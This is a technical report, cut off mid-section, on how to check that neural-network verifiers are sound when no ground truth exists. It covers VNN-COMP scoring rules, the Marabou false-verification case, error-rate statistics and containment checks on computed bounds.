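# Checking that a neural-network verifier is sound when there is nothing to compare it with

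## What a neural-network verifier claims, and why the claim is hard to check

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network behaves as specified on every input in some region. A region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so a proof can cover all of them where testing can check only a finite number. Engineers would like such proofs for networks in aircraft, cars and power grids. Since 2020, developers have entered their verifiers in the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), whose organisers run all the entrants on the same problems.

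A verifier is software, often a large program, and it has bugs like any other. If it reports a proof where none exists, nothing crashes, and the output looks exactly like a correct result. A second tool might expose the error by giving a different answer, but sometimes no second tool exists.

Verifiers prove fairly modest properties. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls it unrealistic to prove that a network recognises cats correctly, because nobody can define that task mathematically. People can define narrower properties. The most studied is robustness, which means that small changes to the input should not change the output. Other properties come from the application. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, concerns networks that take five measurements of a nearby aircraft and pick one of five advisories for the pilot. *Neural Network Verification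 is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the benchmark's properties, that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and closing in.

### The claim itself

Write f for the network, a function from d input numbers to K output numbers, and C for the region of inputs. The property becomes a single number, the margin h(x), which one computes from the network's output and which is positive exactly when the property holds at x. The verification problem, in the notation that Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) use in *SoundnessBench*, is to decide whether

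for all x in C, h(x) > 0.

For an image classifier, C is typically the set of images in which every pixel value is within some radius of its value in a starting image, and h(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong ones. An instance consists of one network, one region and one property.

A very small instance is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Take a network with one input and the margin

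h(x) = 0.8 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for x in [−r, r].

ReLU, the most common building block of modern networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For any x, at most one of the two ReLU terms is above zero, and their sum is |x|, so h(x) = 0.8 − |x|. The margin is smallest at the two ends of the region, where it equals 0.8 − r, so the property holds exactly when r is below 0.8. At r = 0.8 the property fails because the margin at the inputs 0.8 and −0.8 is 0, and it must be above 0. The critical radius, the smallest at which a counterexample appears, is therefore 0.8. The example is useful because anyone can work out the right answer for every r without a verifier and compare a tool's verdict with it.

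A verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Verified" means that it claims to have proved the property, and "falsified" means that it claims to have found a counterexample, which is an input in C whose margin is zero or less. "Unknown" covers everything else, including timeouts. The competition's files describe each problem as a search for a counterexample, so UNSAT (no such input exists) means verified and SAT means falsified.

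A verifier is sound if, whenever it reports "verified", no counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance. A program that always prints "unknown" is sound but useless. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reprints a description of PyRAT, a verifier from the French institute CEA-List. In it, PyRAT's developers claim that the tool's bounds always contain the true result and that, on ReLU networks, it always reaches a yes or a no eventually.

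Not every entrant promises a proof. SobolBox samples the network, searches outward from the most promising samples, and reports UNSAT when the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. Its author calls those verdicts "high-confidence but unsound" in the tool's entry in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

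It can also be unclear exactly what a verifier has proved. A verifier reads the network from a file in one standard format, ONNX, and the property from a file in another, VNN-LIB. Cordeiro and colleagues complain that the ONNX documentation explains the convolution operator, which is common in image networks, in one sentence with no mathematics, and that the first version of VNN-LIB had no formally defined syntax or semantics. Two tools can therefore, in principle, read the same pair of files and prove things about different functions. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing syntax, type system and semantics for the property language, and specifies the minimum that a network format must define for a query to have a fixed meaning.

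### How a verifier reaches its verdict

Many verifiers begin with a quick attack, because finding a counterexample settles the question with little computation. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point in the region and takes small steps in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. If a step leaves the region, PGD moves the point back inside. If the margin reaches zero or below, the verifier returns "falsified" and stops.

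If the attack finds nothing, the verifier has to reason about infinitely many inputs at once. It does this with an abstraction, a simple set that must contain every value the network can produce on the region. The simplest abstraction is an interval. Take a throwaway margin, g(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − x on [−1, 1], which happens to equal 1 everywhere in that region. The verifier pushes the interval through one operation at a time:

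- Adding 1 turns [−1, 1] into [0, 2].
- ReLU turns any interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)], so [0, 2] stays as it is.
- Subtracting x, which lies in [−1, 1], gives [0 − 1, 2 + 1] = [−1, 3].

Each of these rules is an abstract transformer. The final interval contains the true margin, as it must, but its lower end is −1, so the verifier can conclude nothing. The extra width comes from the last step, because intervals do not record that both terms depend on the same x.

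Branch and bound addresses this by splitting the region into pieces. On a piece of width w, the same calculation gives [1 − w, 1 + w]. Halves of width 1 have a lower bound of 0, which is still not above 0. Quarters of width 0.5 have a lower bound of 0.5, so the verifier can report "verified". As long as every transformer is correct, a piece that contains a real counterexample will never have a lower bound above zero, however small the piece is.

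Working tools use tighter shapes than intervals, mainly zonotopes (symmetrical many-sided bodies that record which quantities move together) and linear upper and lower bounds. They split the input region, or split into cases by whether a particular ReLU is on or off. SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen wrote as a baseline for the 2026 competition, is a stripped-down version of the pipeline. It runs PGD, then two successively tighter rounds of linear bounds, and returns "unknown" if those are not enough, without ever splitting. That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, adds branch and bound to the same kind of bounds.

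Albarghouthi distinguishes these methods from constraint-based ones, which write the network and the negation of the property as a system of constraints and pass it to a solver. If the solver finds that the system has no solution, no counterexample exists and the verifier reports "verified". Some tools combine the two approaches by computing bounds first and then calling a solver.

A single faulty step can produce a false verification, such as computing an interval that is slightly too narrow or losing one piece of the region during splitting. An interval that is too wide only slows the verifier and leads to more "unknown" verdicts. A bug that makes a tool unsound therefore also tends to make it look better to anyone who judges verifiers by how much they verify, since the tool now verifies instances that a correct version would have left open.

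### Why "verified" is the verdict nobody can check

A "falsified" verdict can be checked directly because the tool supplies an input as a counterexample. The VNN-COMP organisers run the network on that input with a standard program and see whether the output breaks the property. Rounding errors can make borderline cases unclear, but otherwise the check takes only one run of the network. In 2026 it caught invalid counterexamples from a newcomer called Agate, which came last of thirteen tools, partly because of a last-minute bug in its code for writing out counterexamples. The organisers could check those inputs without knowing how Agate works or what the right verdict was.

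A "verified" verdict usually comes with no proof that can be checked. Some verifiers write out a proof for a separate program to check, but Zhou and colleagues point out that each such scheme is specific to one verifier and can't be used to test others.

In software testing, a test oracle is any means of telling whether a program's answer is right. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, Elaine Weyuker's classic 1982 paper on testing without an oracle, defines a program as non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the right answer some other way is too hard in practice. Verifiers for large networks fit this definition, since they would be unnecessary if the right verdict were easy to find another way.

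Ladner and colleagues, who organise VNN-COMP, write that the ground truth for an instance is "generally not known a priori", and that when tools disagree the burden of proof falls on the tool that claims a violation. This rule seems hard to avoid, since a counterexample is the only available evidence that a third party can check. But it means that a false "verified" result stands until a competing tool produces a counterexample.

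A rival tool's failure to find a counterexample is weak evidence that none exists, because a region can contain counterexamples that are very hard to find. Zhou and colleagues trained small networks with planted counterexamples that strong attacks missed.

The 2026 results illustrate how much must then be taken on trust. Second place went to Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It includes what the team calls a "(maybe new)" solver for branch and bound. Refuted verdicts are penalized heavily, so a tool that finished second is unlikely to have had many. That is some evidence that Vibecheck is sound, but only on instances where a rival was able to refute a wrong verdict.

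### What "nothing to compare it with" can mean

In the simplest case, there is nothing to compare a verifier with because no other tool accepts the network or the property. This used to be common because of limits in the shared file format, VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 could refer to only one network at a time, so nobody could use it to ask whether two networks always agree. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, it also could not express properties of hidden neurons. Version 2.0 allows several networks in one query, and four of the benchmarks in the 2026 competition exist only in the new format.

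Unusual operations inside the network can also leave a verifier with nothing to compare it with. The 2023 benchmark ml4acopf involved proving properties of networks that predict power flows in an electricity grid, and these networks include sines, cosines and sigmoids. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) lists results on it only for α,β-CROWN, which verified 18 instances, falsified one and received no penalties. No other tool had results that could have contradicted those 18 and led to a penalty.

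The α,β-CROWN team wrote in 2023 that branch and bound had until then worked only for ReLU networks, and that they had extended it to general nonlinear operations. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) presents the extension. The evidence it offers is mainly counts of verified instances, shown beside other tools' counts and a row labelled "upper bound". For the paper's four small vision transformers (image networks built on the attention mechanism), the upper bounds are 67, 92, 72 and 69.

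A count of verified inputs above the ceiling would reveal an error, but a count below it doesn't show that the verifier is sound, because an unsound verifier could make too few errors to exceed the ceiling. Comparing the count with those of other tools measures the verifier's strength rather than its correctness, and false verifications would make it look stronger.

*NNV3* (2026) extends an older verifier to networks with uncertain weights, video and other three-dimensional inputs, graph neural networks, and fairness properties. It describes its set-based analysis as sound and separates it from a probabilistic mode for problems too hard for exact guarantees. It also introduces new benchmarks, including ones for malware detection, medical imaging and models of power systems. Keeping the probabilistic results separate is good practice because readers can tell which verdicts are meant as proofs.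 But the soundness claim is about the algorithm, and a new benchmark helps test the code that implements it only if somebody knows the right answers.

More often, other tools accept the instance but run out of time. This is normal for state-of-the-art verifiers. When a new verifier settles instances that no earlier one could, those extra verdicts are the reason to publish it, but there are no other results to check them against. This is still better than having no other tool at all, because the slower tools may solve an easier version of the same instance, such as one with a smaller radius, and a contradiction there would be informative.

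Errors are hardest to notice when tools that share code agree. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple all compute bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, so a "verified" from all three does not amount to three independent checks. A fault in that library can cause errors in all three at once, as one later did in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

Verifiers also share solvers. Six of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition list Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, as a required or optional component. Even tools with independently written code can still share errors. Bright's developers wrote their own program, but it uses bounding methods from the same papers as α,β-CROWN. If a derivation in one of those papers were wrong, a careful reimplementation would reproduce the mistake.

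### The vision-transformer benchmark of 2023

The best-known failure of this kind occurred at VNN-COMP 2023. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed a benchmark of two small vision transformers that classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset. For each instance, a verifier had to determine whether the classification stays correct when every pixel value may change by up to 1/255. To keep the problems interesting, the team removed images for which a basic bounding method already gave a proof or an attack had found a counterexample. That left 100 instances per network, each with a 100-second time limit.

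Two tools have results on it. α,β-CROWN verified 79 of the 200 instances, while Marabou, a verifier from Stanford University and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, verified all 200. Neither tool falsified any instance, so their results never conflicted and Marabou received the full score.

After the competition, the α,β-CROWN team helped uncover a soundness problem in Marabou. Brix and colleagues record in a footnote that, on these networks, Marabou first computed bounds and then passed the remaining problem to Gurobi. The networks contain softmax operations and products of variables, and on such problems Gurobi could return "infeasible", meaning that no counterexample exists, even where counterexamples were expected. Marabou then reported the result as "verified". When Zhou and colleagues wrote, Marabou's authors suspected that the fault lay in the interaction with Gurobi's engine for quadratic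 problems but had not confirmed it.

Some of the 200 properties presumably hold, and at least 79 do if α,β-CROWN was right. The competition produced no usable information about whether the other 121 hold. Soundness describes the verifier as a whole rather than any single verdict, so an unsound verifier can still be right most of the time.

The proposers' filtering hid the error because it removed every instance with a known counterexample, and those were the instances most likely to expose a false verification. A program that printed "verified" without reading its input would have got the same perfect score as Marabou. Marabou finished second overall with 594.1 points, 100 of them from this benchmark, which was the most any benchmark could contribute. Without those points it would have come fourth with 494.1.

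Marabou's developers did not enter it on these vision transformers the following year; *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists eleven other benchmarks for it. The vision transformer benchmark was still in use in 2026, with the same filtering, and its proposers now warn that it may fail to reveal soundness problems. In another of their benchmarks, on the image dataset CIFAR-100, they deliberately kept some instances with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, so that it could expose unsound tools.

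## Measuring a verifier's correctness

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of occasions on which the error could have happened. In the 2026 results that Ladner and colleagues report, five tools each falsified 33 of the 200 instances in the CIFAR-100 benchmark, so a false verification would be recognisable on at least 33 instances. The vision-transformer benchmark has no such instances, because its proposers removed every instance with a known counterexample. Marabou's false-verification rate on it in 2023 was therefore undefined (zero divided by zero), and its perfect score should not be read as a rate of 0%.

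### Four rates and their denominators

Four measures cover most of what people report about a verifier. Each has its own denominator, and a worthless program can get a perfect result on any one of them.

| Measure | What one counts | What one divides by | Worthless program with a perfect result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-verification rate | "Verified" verdicts on instances that have a counterexample | Instances known to have a counterexample | Always prints "unknown" |
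| False-falsification rate | "Falsified" verdicts on instances whose property holds | Instances known to hold | Always prints "verified" |
| Bound-violation rate | Sampled runs in which some value falls outside its computed bounds | All sampled runs | Gives every value the bounds −∞ and +∞ |
| Share decided | "Verified" and "falsified" verdicts | All instances | Guesses every time |

The list includes the share of instances decided because a program that always prints "unknown" is sound but useless. Less extreme versions of this problem are common. A developer who adds a safety margin to every bound will probably lower the first three rates, but the tool will also decide fewer instances. Anyone who sees only the error rates can't tell whether the tool improved or just decides less often.

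The bound-violation rate measures errors in the verifier's intermediate bounds rather than in its verdicts. The tester picks an input in the region, runs the network on it, and checks whether every intermediate value lies inside the bounds that the verifier computed. In the small example from the previous section, ReLU(x) on [−r, r] takes values from 0 to r. Suppose a bug makes the verifier compute [0, 0.9r] instead. Inputs above 0.9r violate this bound and make up 5% of the region, so 100 uniformly random runs would show about five violations. A tester who tried only the two ends of the region would see a violation in half the runs. The rate therefore depends on how the tester samples, and it isn't the probability that a verdict is wrong.

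A user of a verifier usually wants to know what share of its "verified" verdicts are false. That share depends on the mix of instances as well as on the tool. Suppose a tool verifies 60% of the properties that hold and wrongly verifies 2% of those that don't. On 100 instances of which 50 have counterexamples, it gives about 30 correct "verified" verdicts and one false one, so about 3% of its "verified" verdicts are false. If only five of the 100 have counterexamples, the share falls to 0.2%, and if 90 do, it rises to 23%. A published figure for this share therefore means little without the proportion of instances that had counterexamples.

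Some published results combine several of these measures in one fraction. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) ran five verifiers on 225 instances whose properties hold by construction. Their main chart shows the fraction of instances each verifier got right. On one group of 31 instances, α,β-CROWN was correct on 19, but that fraction alone doesn't show how many of the other 12 were timeouts and how many false falsifications. The difference matters because they report false falsifications by several tools, many on instances very close to the critical radius.

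Every property in that set holds, so the set can't reveal a false verification. A program that always printed "verified" would score 225 out of 225. Troxell and colleagues separately tried instances that do have counterexamples and found a bug that made one popular verifier wrongly report "verified". The developers have since fixed it.

### What zero errors can establish

Suppose a verifier gives no false verification in 206 independent tests on instances with counterexamples. If its true failure rate on such tests is p, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^206. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

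(1 − p)^206 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/206) ≈ 0.0144.

Passing all 206 tests puts the 95% upper limit on the tool's failure rate at about 1.4%, because a tool that failed on one test in 70 would have a 5% chance of passing them all. Dividing 3 by the number of tests approximates this limit and gives 1.5% here.

Lowering the upper limit to 1% takes 299 tests without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. Most existing benchmarks are smaller than that. SAT ReLU, a VNN-COMP benchmark whose author knows the correct answers in advance, has 50 instances with counterexamples and 50 without. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools (Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright and α,β-CROWN) answered all 100 correctly in 2026. Zero false verifications on the 50 instances with counterexamples still leaves an upper limit of 5.8%, which is a weak guarantee for a program meant to produce proofs.

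Even that limit applies only to tests of the same kind, because the calculation treats the tests as a random sample from a larger population. For SAT ReLU, that population is small ReLU networks that encode logic formulas. A tool could pass every such test and still mishandle softmax, which these networks don't contain.

The other assumption, that instances are independent, often fails. The vision-transformer benchmark has 200 instances but only two networks. If a verifier mishandles a layer in one network, it may get many of that network's instances wrong. In the worst case, it is either right on all of a network's instances or wrong on all of them, so the 200 instances amount to two tests. Zero failures in two tests gives an upper limit of 78% on the failure rate.

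The effective number of independent tests usually lies between 2 and 200. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of instances per network and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same network. With m = 100 and a correlation of 0.1, 200 instances count as about 18 independent ones, and the upper limit is about 15%. Nobody knows the correlation for any given verifier, so it's safer to spread tests over many networks than to rely on the correction. SAT ReLU does this by using a separate network for each of its 100 instances.

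A tester can also learn nothing about a verifier's proofs from a correct answer. If the verifier's opening attack finds the counterexample, the run ends before the bounding code, which produces the proofs, has done anything. To avoid this, benchmarks such as SoundnessBench plant counterexamples that attacks tend to miss. A tester with access to the verifier's settings can also switch the attack off. An "unknown" result is similarly uninformative, since the tool has avoided a false verification without reaching a verdict.

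A verifier that gives even one false "verified" is unsound, however many tests it has passed, so none of these percentages measures a degree of soundness. No number of passed tests proves that the next verdict will be right. The upper limit only describes how often a tester should expect failures on tests like those already tried.

### How VNN-COMP scores a verdict

The competition awards 10 points for a correct "verified" or "falsified", deducts 150 for an incorrect result, and gives nothing for "unknown", a timeout or a crash. One penalty cancels 15 correct answers. If a tool guesses and is right with probability p, its expected score per guess is 10p − 150(1 − p) points, which is positive only if p is above 93.75%.

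That threshold assumes that somebody catches every wrong answer. For a "verified" verdict, catching it means that a rival must produce a valid counterexample. Let c be the chance that the instance has a counterexample and q the chance that a rival finds it if so. The expected score from printing "verified" is then

10(1 − cq) − 150cq = 10 − 160cq.

This is positive whenever cq is below 1/16. If rivals always find counterexamples (q = 1), the tool should guess only when the probability that no counterexample exists is above 93.75%. If they find only one in ten, guessing raises its expected score even when the instance has a 60% chance of having a counterexample. On a benchmark where no rival can find any, guessing always raises its expected score.

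One case in the 2026 results looks similar to Marabou's in 2023. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, verified all 200 vision-transformer instances. α,β-CROWN came next with 123, and no tool falsified any. ACT received no penalty and the full 100 points for the benchmark. Ladner and colleagues don't call ACT's verdicts wrong, and the verdicts may be correct. But on the CIFAR-100 networks, ACT verified only 35 instances to α,β-CROWN's 127, so its lead of 77 on a harder architecture deserves a close look, which the scoring can't provide.

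SobolBox's "verified" verdicts are admittedly unsound, but the organisers counted 204 of them as correct in 2026 because no rival tool refuted them. Many of these verdicts were probably true. On two benchmarks, SobolBox tied for first place with tools that, unlike it, had tried to prove the properties.

The final ranking also weakens the penalty for incorrect answers. For each benchmark, the organisers divide a tool's points by the best tool's points and multiply by 100. They then add up these scores across benchmarks. In the published tables, a tool with negative points on a benchmark gets a score of 0 for it. On safeNLP, a benchmark of small sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 incorrect ones. The first 65 errors cancelled the 9,630 points it had earned for correct answers, and the other 21 did not change its score.

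NeuralSAT lost about 140 of a possible 2,400 ranking points because of its 94 errors, and finished fourth instead of third. α,β-CROWN lost 17 points for a single error, on SoundnessBench, which is more than ten times NeuralSAT's loss per error. That's an odd incentive for a competition about soundness, although averaging over benchmarks keeps one bad benchmark from deciding the whole result.

### Who wins when tools disagree

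The 2025 VNN-COMP report, by Kaulen and colleagues, gives the same burden-of-proof rule as the 2026 report, under which a claimed violation is correct exactly if the tool produces a valid counterexample. One valid counterexample therefore overrides any number of "verified" results from other tools. Troxell and colleagues cite the 2025 report when they write that VNN-COMP uses majority voting if verifiers disagree because of numerical tolerance, but the rules in that report don't support this. When numerical tolerance did cause trouble in 2025, the organisers published two sets of results, one with a tolerance and one without. The only vote in the rules is the one in which participants choose the benchmarks for the main track, which may be the source of the confusion.

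The actual rule prevents several tools with the same faulty bounding library from outvoting the one tool that found a real counterexample, which could happen under majority voting.

Another criticism in the same paper is much better supported. Troxell and colleagues point out that when no verifier finds a valid counterexample, the competition assumes the verifiers are sound and treats the instance as robust. The examples of ACT and SobolBox show that the scoring does in effect work this way.

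The organisers could check results against the correct answers on benchmarks such as SAT ReLU, where these are known. Both the 2025 and the 2026 report list this among ideas for future competitions, saying that the organisers "will explore using the known correct results as the ground truth". Until they adopt this check, a false "verified" can earn 10 points even where the benchmark's proposer could immediately show that it's wrong.

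### When a counterexample counts

If a counterexample decides every dispute, the rules must define precisely what counts as one. This is hard because computers round numbers, so two machines can compute slightly different outputs from the same input. In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another.

Earlier competitions dealt with rounding by accepting counterexamples that missed the specification by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on the input region makes the region larger, so a property that holds on the original region may fail on the larger one. The organisers could then, in principle, have to accept both one tool's proof of the original property and another tool's counterexample to the relaxed version.

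In the small example, the margin is 0.8 − |x|, so at radius r = 0.79995 the property holds, with a smallest margin of 0.00005. Tool A correctly reports "verified", but Tool B reports "falsified" and gives x = 0.8 as a counterexample, where the margin is exactly zero. That input lies 0.00005 outside the region, so a check with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs would accept it.

In 2026 the organisers changed the test as follows:

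- The input must satisfy the specification exactly, with no tolerance. Tool B's input now fails.
- The organisers ignore the output that the tool reports and recompute it with fixed software: ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU.
- If the recomputed output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct. It earns 10 points, and any tool that reported "verified" loses 150.
- If the output violates the property only when one allows an error of 0.0001, the tool still earns its 10 points, but the organisers can't use the counterexample to penalise anyone else.

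Under this rule, a tolerance can no longer turn a true property into an officially false one, but opposite answers can still both earn points. If Tool B returns x = 0.79995 instead, the input is inside the region and the margin there is 0.00005, which is within the allowed error. Tool B gets 10 points for "falsified" and Tool A keeps its 10 for "verified". The organisers call the rule a compromise, and it's a sensible one because the alternative is to penalise tools for unavoidable rounding differences.

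The compromise can hide soundness errors, though. Suppose the true margin at some input is slightly below zero, but ONNX Runtime computes it as slightly above. The counterexample is real, but it falls into the tolerated class, so a tool that wrongly reported "verified" is not caught. Fixing the software version makes such outcomes repeatable but not correct. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the reference run is itself a rounded computation, while many verifiers reason about exact arithmetic. The hardware can also vary, because the check runs on the type of machine that each team chose for its tool.

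### Incorrect results in 2025 and 2026

The table lists each tool's incorrect results in the main track of the two most recent competitions, as reported by Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues. The last column gives the tool's incorrect results in 2026 as a share of all its scored answers that year, correct and incorrect. A dash means the tool did not compete.

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 0.000001 | 2026 | Share of answers, 2026 |
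|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | – | 955 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 | 3.4% |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 | 4.0% |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 | 0.9% |
| ACT | – | – | 10 | 0.6% |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 | 0.4% |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 | 0.1% |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.03% |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0% |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Vibecheck, Bright, n2v | – | – | 0 | 0% |

The organisers label these counts "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. They include cases where a tool verifies a false property, reports a violation where none exists, or finds a real violation but writes it to the file incorrectly. Only the first case makes a tool unsound, so the counts do not give the number of false verifications.

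Agate accounts for 84% of the 2026 total. The bug in its code for writing out counterexamples contributed to that, but probably doesn't explain all of Agate's incorrect results. Agate had 15 of them on ml4acopf, the power-grid benchmark. α,β-CROWN verified 62 of that benchmark's 69 instances, falsified six and left one undecided, so at least eight of Agate's 15 were on instances that α,β-CROWN had verified. Unless α,β-CROWN was wrong about those eight, there were no real counterexamples for Agate to write out.

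For NeuralSAT the cause is less clear. Of its 94 incorrect results, 86 were on safeNLP, as were 54 of nnenum's 58. The results tables don't separate wrong proofs from rejected counterexamples. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code. If the 2026 entry is accurate rather than left over from 2025, the rise from 5 to 94 came from something other than the tool. The stricter check on inputs may explain the rise, because a counterexample that rounding has pushed just outside the region now fails. This is a guess, and confirming it would require going through the individual files.

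In the 2025 figures, raising the tolerance from zero to one millionth increased the total number of errors from 62 to 495. For every tool, correct "verified" verdicts fell by the same number as errors rose, while the number of correct "falsified" verdicts did not change. So all 433 additional errors were "verified" verdicts overturned by counterexamples accepted only with the tolerance. SobolBox accounts for 382 of them, a third of all its "verified" verdicts.

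Some of those 433 may have been true properties that the tolerance made false, the flaw that the 2026 rule removes. Others may have been actual false verifications that rounding had hidden. We can't tell from the totals how many there were of each.

SobolBox's fall from 55 or 437 errors to 2 is just as hard to interpret, because the counterexample rule and the set of benchmarks both changed between the two competitions, and SobolBox reported far fewer "verified" verdicts in 2026. Its error share of 0.4% is lower than NeuralSAT's 3.4%, although SobolBox is the tool whose author does not claim it is sound. The share is low partly because the denominator counts its 204 unrefuted verdicts as correct answers.

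## Checking computed bounds against sampled runs and other abstractions

The competition can penalise a false "verified" only if a rival finds a counterexample. But most verifiers compute bounds, often thousands of them, on the values inside the network before they reach a verdict. Anyone who can run the network can check these bounds without a second tool and without knowing the correct verdict.

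### The containment check

In this report, the containment check is the test that produces the bound-violation rate. The tester saves the bounds that the verifier computes for every layer, then compares the values from each sampled run with those bounds, layer by layer.

A single value outside its bounds by more than rounding error proves that something is wrong. Passing this check is much weaker evidence of soundness, because the bounds may still fail at an untested input.

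The small example, with margin h(x) = 0.8 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), illustrates the check. At r = 1 the true minimum is −0.2, so the property is false. Suppose the tester has switched off the verifier's opening attack, so the verdict depends on the bounds alone. The table compares three rules for the upper bound on ReLU(x).

| Upper bound on ReLU(x) | Resulting lower bound on the margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
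| 1 (intervals) | −1.2 | Unknown |
| x/2 + 1/2 (a sound line) | −0.2 | Unknown |
| x/2 + 1/4 (a faulty line) | +0.3 | Verified, wrongly |

For each of the two lines, the verifier applies the same rule to ReLU(−x) and adds the results. The x terms cancel, so the upper bound on the sum is 1 for the sound line and 0.5 for the faulty one. The sound line gives the exact minimum because it keeps the dependence of both terms on the same x, which intervals lose.

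The faulty line lies below ReLU(x) whenever |x| is above 0.5. At x = 1, for instance, the neuron outputs 1, but the line gives an upper bound of 0.75. The bound is wrong on half of the region, so a few random inputs are enough to find the fault.

The check also works when the verdict is right. At r = 0.5 the faulty line becomes x/2 + 1/8, and the verifier computes a lower bound of 0.55 on the margin. The true minimum is 0.3, so "verified" is correct and comparing verdicts could not reveal a problem. But running the network at x = 0.5 gives a margin of 0.3, which shows that the computed bound is wrong. A tester can therefore find a soundness bug using only properties that hold, which is a large advantage on benchmarks whose proposers removed all known counterexamples.

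Checking bounds this way requires access to the verifier's internals. An outsider can add a few lines to an open-source tool to save its bounds, but can't do that with PyRAT, for example, which has a closed-source licence.

### Tracing a violation to its cause

With intervals, the bug is usually in the first layer with a violation, because each layer's bounds come directly from those of the layer before. With abstractions that represent relationships between values, the bug may be in a different layer.

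*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) defines zonotopes through shared symbols, with each value written as a centre plus a weighted sum of symbols that range over [−1, 1]. Suppose two neurons both output x, for x in [−1, 1]. In a correct zonotope, both are ε. If a sign error turns the second into −ε, its interval is still [−1, 1], because the signs of the weights don't affect the interval, so every sampled run passes at this layer. If the next layer adds the two neurons, the verifier computes ε − ε = 0 while the network returns 2x, so the violation appears one layer after the mistake.

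A stricter check evaluates the formula for each neuron at the sampled input, which catches the error where it occurs. Because ε stands for the input, the faulty formula gives −0.6 at x = 0.6 for a neuron that outputs 0.6. The tester should likewise evaluate each linear bound at the sampled input, as well as comparing the final numbers. Some verifiers substitute these bounds straight into the formula for a later layer and never compute numerical bounds on the ReLU outputs. With such a verifier, the first numerical violation in the small example would appear at the margin, although the mistake is in the ReLU rule.

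Which errors the check can find also depends on the program that runs the network. A verifier usually converts the ONNX file into its own representation. If the tester runs that converted network, a violation suggests a bug in the bounding code, but the check misses conversion errors because the samples and the bounds both describe the same wrong function. If the tester runs the original file in separate software such as ONNX Runtime, the check covers the conversion too. If the tester does both and only the original network fails, the error is probably in the conversion.

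The input region should likewise come from the property file rather than from the verifier. To test their benchmark, Zhou and colleagues planted bugs in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, one of which made the radius slightly too small and moved the intermediate bounds towards the network's values at the unperturbed input. A tester who took the region from this verifier would sample only from the smaller region and might miss the bug. Sampling from the region in the property file makes the bug easy to find. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so if the verifier has shrunk the radius by 1%, practically every random input has at least one value outside the verifier's range.

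Rounding limits how small a violation the check can detect. Lemesle and colleagues explain that PyRAT rounds each operation in the pessimistic direction, so that its range contains the exact real-number result. But the sampled run also rounds, so its result may fall just outside a correct range. Repeating a suspicious run in higher precision usually shows whether the violation is real. PyRAT offers this rounding only on CPUs, and users can turn it off for speed, so a tester should check the tool in the mode that people will use.

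### Loose bounds can hide a fault

Suppose an interval-based verifier has the bug from the previous section, which sets every ReLU's upper bound 10% too low. On the small example at r = 0.85, it bounds each ReLU by 0.765 and computes a lower bound on the margin of 0.8 − 1.53 = −0.73. The true minimum is −0.05, so the computed bound is true even though its derivation is wrong. No input can violate it, and a tester who checks only the margin will never find the bug.

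At this stage the verifier returns a harmless "unknown". Branch and bound then splits the region at zero. On the half from 0 to 0.85, ReLU(−x) is always 0, and the lower bound becomes 0.8 − 0.765 = +0.035. The other half gives the same number, so the verifier wrongly reports "verified". Splitting tightened the interval bounds, which had been loose enough to hide the fault.

Checking the ReLU outputs as well as the margin would have exposed this bug before any split, at inputs with |x| above 0.765, which make up 10% of the region. Checking the margin again on each piece would have exposed it after the split, since the margin at x = 0.85 is −0.05. That input is also a counterexample, but a bound violation need not be one.

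### Why random inputs stop working in many dimensions

With one input coordinate, random sampling rarely misses a sizeable fault. To see how this changes with more coordinates, we can add ten copies of the small example, each with its own coordinate. The margin becomes 8 minus the sum of the ten |xᵢ|, and the critical radius is still 0.8. If the verifier uses a line that is slightly too low, x/2 + 0.49r instead of x/2 + 0.5r, its lower bound on the margin is 8 − 9.8r, while the true minimum is 8 − 10r. At r = 0.81, the computed bound is +0.062 but the true minimum is −0.1, so the verifier falsely reports "verified".

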